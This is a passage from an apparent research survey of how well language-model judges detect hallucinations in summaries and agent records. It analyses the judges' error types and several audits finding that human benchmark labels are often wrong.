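| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B: F1 | Spans per text | DeepSeek-R1 70B: F1 | Spans per text |
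|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Without the detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| With five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Both models marked more spans without the guidelines and agreed less with the human labels, which fits the idea that guidelines prevent unnecessary flags. The evidence for including examples is weaker, because they helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Kasner and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines and advise against examples, which they think may distract the model because they are long and complicated.

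The step-by-step prompt produced a kind of miss that FINAL's categories don't cover. Llama marked only a third as many spans as before, and its F1 fell by more than half. Kasner and colleagues call this overthinking, because the model left real errors unmarked when it could find some argument against them. It had detected these errors before dismissing them. In the pool example, it might note that €500,000 differs from €400,000, then dismiss the difference on the assumption that the higher price includes tax. This could be poor reasoning, or the step-by-step prompt may have raised the amount of evidence needed for Llama to flag anything.

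### Which errors remain in newer models?

FINAL's error categories are based on older models. The version Peisakhovsky and colleagues published in July 2026 reports the same best score as before, and no published study seems to have repeated their error analysis on later models.

SHAM-Bench provides more recent but rougher evidence. Huang and Lane counted a human-marked span as found if a prompted judge marked any part of it. By that measure, the judge found 7,542 of 10,066 spans, or 74.9%. GPT-5.4 then sorted the missed spans by type and attributed most of them to mistakes in the human labels. It attributed 14% of all missed spans to overgeneralisation (as if the pool summary had said that all of Delft's pools would close), 11% to unsupported details, 7% to misattribution and 3% to subjective language.

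Unsupported details made up only about a third of the misses that GPT-5.4 attributed to the judge, while true and false additions together made up 119 of GPT-4o's 150 misses in FINAL. This difference doesn't show that newer judges have overcome the problem, because the texts and categories differ and a model did the sorting. If GPT-5.4 tends to accept unsupported additions when they are true, it would have attributed the miss to the human label, not the judge, whenever a person had marked such an addition.

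In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu and colleagues gave two tasks to a set of 14 models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The first was to find planted errors without a source, and thinking helped the Qwen3 models on this task. In the second, all 14 models read records of AI agents' work, which included the agent's plan, its calls to software tools and the results. Each faulty record contained one planted mistake. In one example, a tool returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. The record itself is the source, so the judge has to compare its parts rather than rely on memory.

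The table gives percentages for five of the models. Half of the items in each task were clean. The models could also answer "uncertain" for half a point. The second column excludes those answers. All figures are for English except those in the last column.

| Judge | Correct when it gave a verdict | Answered "uncertain" | F1 for locating errors | Located errors it also corrected | Agent records, English | Agent records, Chinese |
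|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 17 | 73 | 86 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 16 | 43 | 64 | 72 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 56 | 43 | 57 | 71 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74 | 9 | 47 | 65 | 66 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 67 | 55 |

In the task without a source, most judges were much better at saying that a passage contained an error than at finding it. GPT-5.4 also failed to supply the true fact for over a third of the errors it found. This is probably due to a lack of knowledge rather than weak reasoning or a misread task. GPT-5-mini instead declined to judge more than half of the items and was right about 84% of the rest.

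The agent records show a different weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of Qwen3-8B in the task without a source, but it led by only about six points on the English records, where its broader knowledge was of little use because all the information was in the record. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low scores to long records in which each step depends on earlier ones. Even strong models therefore still had trouble comparing statements across a long text, though the models tested now have newer successors.

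The Chinese records seemed harder still. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored exactly 50% and never answered "uncertain", and its other scores suggest that it called every record faulty. This could reflect an extreme decision threshold or a reaction to something the clean records had in common. In a manual check of a sample, 84% of the planted mistakes in the Chinese records were valid, compared with 92% in the English ones, so flawed items could explain part of the difference.

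The individual mistakes that Qiu and colleagues describe went away when a Qwen3 model was allowed to think. Without thinking, it misjudged a passage that put a university in "Prague, Hungary" and a correct sentence about the director of a 2014 crime film. With thinking, it got both right. The model had the knowledge it needed but hadn't applied it, and reasoning is most likely to fix errors of this kind. The remaining errors more often occur when the judge lacks the fact or has to keep track of a long record.

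These results don't show whether newer judges still accept true additions, because a true addition isn't an error when there is no source. The closest evidence comes from Valjakka and colleagues, who tested a strict rule against unsupported additions. GPT-5.4 seems able to flag true information when instructed to, at least in short answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted many true additions.

### The errors sorted by cause

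The table below groups the kinds of error by their most likely cause. It can't show how common each cause is, because the studies sampled different tasks in different ways. Some placements depend on the judge's own explanation, which isn't always the real reason for its error.

| Kind of error | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a true addition | Knowledge interference | GPT-4o caught most of these additions once they were false. A judge that had misread its task as checking truth would do the same. |
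| Accepts a false addition | Undecided | The judge may believe the addition, or may not have checked it. |
| Misses a changed fact | Reasoning | Both versions are in front of the judge, and they conflict. |
| Misses facts combined wrongly | Reasoning | The judge finds the right words in the source but not what they describe. Some cases may be lenient readings. |
| Misses an overgeneralisation or misattribution | Reasoning | The source contains what the judge needs to notice the difference. |
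| Overlooks something the source states | Reasoning | The judge is checking for support and fails to find it. |
| Misses a valid deduction | Reasoning | The judge checks the right claim but doesn't connect the sentences that support it. |
| Objects to something in neither text | Reasoning | The judge misreads what the summary or source says. |
| Misreads structured data | Reasoning | The judge denies that the data contains something it does contain. |
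| Objects to an omission | Task comprehension | The comparison is correct, but the task covers only what the text contains. |
| Gives a real problem the wrong label | Task comprehension | The judge finds the problem but doesn't apply the definitions of the labels. |
| Flags rounding, formatting or opinion | Task comprehension | The judge sees the text correctly and counts too much as an error. |
| Objects to a harmless change of wording | Undecided | The judge may require identical words, or may not see that the meaning is the same. |
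| Notices an error and argues itself out of it | Undecided | The argument may be bad, or the judge may want more evidence before it flags anything. |
| Marks a span and then calls it correct | Undecided | The verdict and the explanation conflict, so neither shows which rule the judge applied. |
| Suspects an error but can't locate or correct it, without a source | Undecided | The judge may simply not know the fact. |
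| Flags every agent record | Undecided | The threshold may be too low, or the clean records may contain real faults. |

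## How much of the measured error lies in the human labels?

Faulty human labels may account for a large share of the measured error. In one audit, correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous ones closed nearly half of the gap between o1's score and a perfect one. In another, the measured error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on one dataset fell from 12.3% to 3.8%. Both audits may overstate the labels' share of the error, because the researchers checked only labels that a model had disagreed with, and read the model's reasons before deciding which was right.

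### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

Suppose an annotator reads the pool summary quickly, overlooks the €500,000, lets Vermeer pass as common knowledge and labels the summary clean. A judge that flags the price has done its job, but the scoring counts a false positive. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a judge gives the true answer with probability a, independently of the labelling mistakes, its measured accuracy is:

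measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, so its error rate looks almost three times as high as it is. Mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators make its error rate look lower than it is. A judge that was wrong on exactly the mislabeled items would be right only 90% of the time but score 100%.

Many labels reflect the annotators' conventions rather than mistakes. One team may accept "about €400,000" for a cost of €398,000, while another marks it as an error. Examples from a dataset show the judge which convention applies there, so its score on that dataset can rise even if it gets no better at comparing texts. Training has the same effect on a larger scale, which helps explain why detectors trained on RAGTruth did so much worse on other datasets in Huang and Lane's tests.

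### An audit of 1,749 labels

Seo and colleagues checked the labels in their collection before using it to compare prompts. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged all 1,749 items, and at least one disagreed with the human label on about 40%. GPT-4o mini then graded the reasoning behind the verdicts. The audit kept only the 344 items for which the reasoning was complete, fitted the verdict and contained no unsound step.

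Two of the paper's authors read each of these items along with a model's reasoning. They judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

| Result | Items | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | Both checkers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable |
| Model error | 68 | Both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable |
| Ambiguous | 159 | Any other combination |

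Only a fifth of the 344 items were clear model errors. In about half of those, the model missed a detail in the statement, and in over a third it misinterpreted the evidence.

That fifth is too low an estimate for all disagreements. The grading step had discarded about 350 disagreements in which the model's reasoning looked poor, and nobody checked those by hand. If all of them were model errors, bad or ambiguous labels would account for about 40% of the disagreements rather than 80%. The checkers also knew the model's judgment, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but cautioned them not to trust it fully.

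The mislabelled and ambiguous items together make up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues had already filtered out vague statements and balanced the labels, so they warn against applying this figure to the original datasets. The figure also leaves out any item on which all four models agreed with a wrong label.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

The two checkers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items. They rechecked 171 items to correct slips, but many disagreements remained. Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous items by main cause.

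| Kind | Share | What makes the label debatable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or only hints at the answer | The statement gives a person's full name, and the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The wording has more than one reasonable reading | A betting company says that its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement says it apologised |
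| Knowledge | 20.1% | The answer depends on a fact from outside the document | "Red Devils" and "United" match only for a reader who knows that both mean Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The answer depends on how exact a number has to be | The document says 1000.3 and the statement says 1000 |

The remaining 2.5% fitted none of these.

The cases that involve outside knowledge overlap with knowledge interference. A judge that matches "Red Devils" to "United" uses a fact that isn't in the source, which is a mistake only under a strict rule against outside knowledge.

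These items also show that a prompt can raise a score by changing the judge's standard. The published percentages imply that o1 accepted 136 of the 159 statements with the zero-shot prompt, yet it hardly ever matched the original labels. Most of those labels must therefore have been "not attributable". With nine examples and a stricter written rule, o1 accepted 96. On items like these, anything that makes a judge stricter will bring it closer to the labels. The nine examples came from other data, so o1 can't have learned the test sets' labeling conventions from them. FaithJudge's examples came from the test set's annotators, so some of its gain may come from learning their conventions.

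### What happened to the scores

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels, removed the 159 ambiguous items and rescored the judges, leaving out the four models that had helped find the bad labels. The table gives macro F1 with zero-shot prompts. MiniCheck is a 7-billion-parameter detector trained for the task.

| Judge | Before | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 |
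| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 → 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8 → 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 → 9 |

Every score rose, by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck had looked better than o1 and ended up more than four points behind it.

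Some of this was inevitable, because an item could be corrected or removed only if a strong general-purpose model had disagreed with its label. The clean-up therefore favours judges that tend to agree with those models. The scores on the ambiguous items fit this explanation. MiniCheck did best, with a macro F1 of 30.9, while Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5 and o1 only 9.4, far below what guessing would give. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. That may be true, but the selection alone could produce this order, because o1 probably shares more verdicts with the four screening models than a small or specialised judge does.

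### Three more checks on human labels

The labels in DeFacto, the dataset behind FINAL, were too lenient. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of its 500 "clean" summaries, so a perfect judge tested on the original labels would seem to raise a false alarm on about a quarter of them. The annotators were much more reliable when they did report an error. In a sample of 400 faulty summaries, only 21 of the 655 recorded errors turned out not to be errors.

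GPT-4o had flagged the errors that the annotators missed, and its suggestions may have swayed the people who reviewed them. Two of the reviewers mostly agreed with each other, but both had read the same suggestions, so their agreement doesn't rule out that influence.

SHAM-Bench gives a less certain figure. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed as labelling errors. No person checked these decisions, but if they were all correct, GPT-5-mini found about 89% of the valid spans, not 74.9%. Huang and Lane define labelling errors broadly, to include duplicates, fragments and connecting words as well as content that the source supports, so many of these labels may be untidy rather than false.

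Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task to mark errors in texts written from structured data. The researchers then checked 108 of the marked spans.

| Verdict on the human annotation | Spans |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 7 |

The paper reports that 45.3% of the annotations were correct. For a judge that only has to say whether a text contains an error, the 17 wrong categories matter less than the 31 spans (29%) that were simply incorrect. Each span had one checker, and the sample is small. Still, these labels would be a poor standard for scoring a judge, because it could be right and get little credit. Of the text marked in model annotations that Kasner and colleagues judged correct, only 24% overlapped with a human annotation of the same category, and 51% with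 one of any category.

The audits differ on whether people flag too much or too little, partly because each one checked different cases. Peisakhovsky and colleagues searched for errors that people had missed. Huang and Lane examined spans that people had marked and the judge hadn't, so they could only find labels that were too strict. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, more than half of the corrected labels changed from "not attributable" to "attributable", probably because the zero-shot prompt included an instruction to accept whatever the document strongly implied. Estimating the overall error rate would require a random sample of labels, including those that match every model's output.

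### Did the explanations persuade the adjudicators?

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries for hallucinations, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The summaries came from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a short reason and quoted the first hallucinated span it found. Two of the authors then adjudicated 141 summaries on which the dataset's label and the two models did not all agree. These were all such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

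The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how often the adjudicators upheld a model's verdict against the dataset's label.

| Who disagreed with the label | Model said "hallucinated" | Model said "consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 3 of 3 | 1 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 26 of 31 | 0 of 4 |
| Both models | 43 of 44 | 27 of 40 |
| Total | 72 of 78 | 28 of 63 |

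With the new labels, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

The adjudication may have favored the models. The adjudicators saw the models' reasons but none from the original annotators, and a fluent explanation can persuade people of something false. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote decided it, and the two models held two of the five votes. The vote could have affected at most 22 cases, because the adjudicators agreed on all the others from the start.

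The table gives some evidence that the adjudicators were not simply persuaded by whatever reason they were shown. Both kinds of verdict came with a reason, yet they upheld 92% of the "hallucinated" verdicts and only 44% of the "consistent" ones. But the reason for a "hallucinated" verdict may be more persuasive, because it identifies particular words and what is wrong with them.

The adjudicators may also have been strict. They chose "hallucinated" in 107 of the 141 cases and used their own definitions of the term, so some of the original labels may have been reasonable under a looser definition. To measure persuasion directly, researchers could hide the explanations from half of the adjudicators, or ask a model to argue for the wrong verdict and see how often people accept it.

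### One bad sentence in a good summary

A blind review suggests that many of the disputed labels are wrong. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five small and medium-sized models judge, sentence by sentence, summaries that four datasets label as faithful. They then reviewed up to 25 summaries per dataset in which all five models had rejected the same sentence. The annotator saw neither the models' output nor the dataset's label, and found 61 of the 78 rejected sentences unsupported, 6 supported and 11 unclear.

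A person who had read no argument still sided with the models 78% of the time, so persuasion can't be the only reason people side with models. The review wasn't fully blind, though, because the annotator had to label only the rejected sentences and could guess that they were suspect. Sentences that all five models reject are also likely to be the clearest cases.

Zhang and colleagues also propose an explanation for how such errors escape. Most datasets define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is supported, but annotators often give one label to the whole summary. They may be judging whether it is mostly right. With a score of 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, the two rules are:

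strict rule = the lowest of the sentence scores

averaging = the sum of the sentence scores / the number of sentences

A summary with two good sentences and one bad one gets 0 under the strict rule, which takes the lowest sentence score, and 0.67 under averaging. If people follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the lowest score than with the average. In two of the four datasets, the labels correlated better with the average for all five models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five models.

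Model mistakes could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest score completely but the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes a model could make before the comparison became unreliable. They estimated the models' real error rates from 492 hand-labelled sentences, and every model's rate was below the limit.

However, the two datasets with the clearest pattern are not the best evidence. One is HaluEval, whose labels mostly record which summaries ChatGPT was told to write with hallucinations, rather than an annotator's overall impression. In the other, over half of the hand-checked sentences were fragments or too unclear to label.

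A follow-up test is more convincing. It used two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues split each sentence into small claims, and the human label correlated better with the average over those claims for every model on both datasets. They also reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted although all five models rejected one of the claims, and confirmed an error in nine.

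If people do average over the whole summary, a judge that follows its instructions exactly is marked wrong for correct flags. Few-shot examples from such a dataset would also wrongly teach the judge that one bad sentence in a good summary doesn't matter.

### Asking a model to copy the label

Rechecking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones to check first. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) test a label by putting it and its item into a few-shot prompt as one of the examples, then asking the model to label that same item. The instructions describe the task and don't mention copying. The model will usually repeat a label it finds plausible. If it gives a different answer, the label is suspect, and the model's answer is a possible correction.

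For the pool summary, the prompt would include the summary labeled "clean", then other examples, then the same summary without a label. If the judge answers "hallucinated", its answer contradicts the label given in the prompt.

The test is meant to be more tolerant than comparing labels with the model's ordinary predictions. A model may give one answer the highest probability and still give another a reasonable one. If the second answer is the label, including it in the prompt should be enough to make the model choose it. Only labels that the model rates as very improbable should fail.

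Chochlakis and colleagues used random labels as a control, because a model that copies them as readily as real ones isn't checking the labels. In a task on emotions in tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B copied the real labels far more often than the random ones. When shown a random label, they gave answers that were closer to the original human label, which they hadn't seen. Smaller models tended to copy whatever label they were shown.

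People then assessed some of the results. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini tended to reject the labels that people also found unreasonable, but for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B this match wasn't statistically significant. People preferred the replacements from GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini to the original labels, but showed no such preference for the ordinary predictions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Correcting the labels had little practical effect. When the researchers replaced the suspect labels throughout two datasets, a small model trained and tested on them gained at most 0.003 in F1. When they replaced only the training labels, its F1 fell by about 0.01.

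These experiments covered emotions, moral judgments and harmful language, where several labels can be reasonable. For hallucinations, the test has an additional weakness, because it flags labels that conflict strongly with the model's own predictions, and the model may be wrong. Suppose an annotator has correctly labelled "Vermeer's birthplace" as unsupported. A judge prone to knowledge interference might not copy that label, because the phrase is true. The test would then report a good label as suspect, so a person still has to compare the phrase with the source before changing the label.
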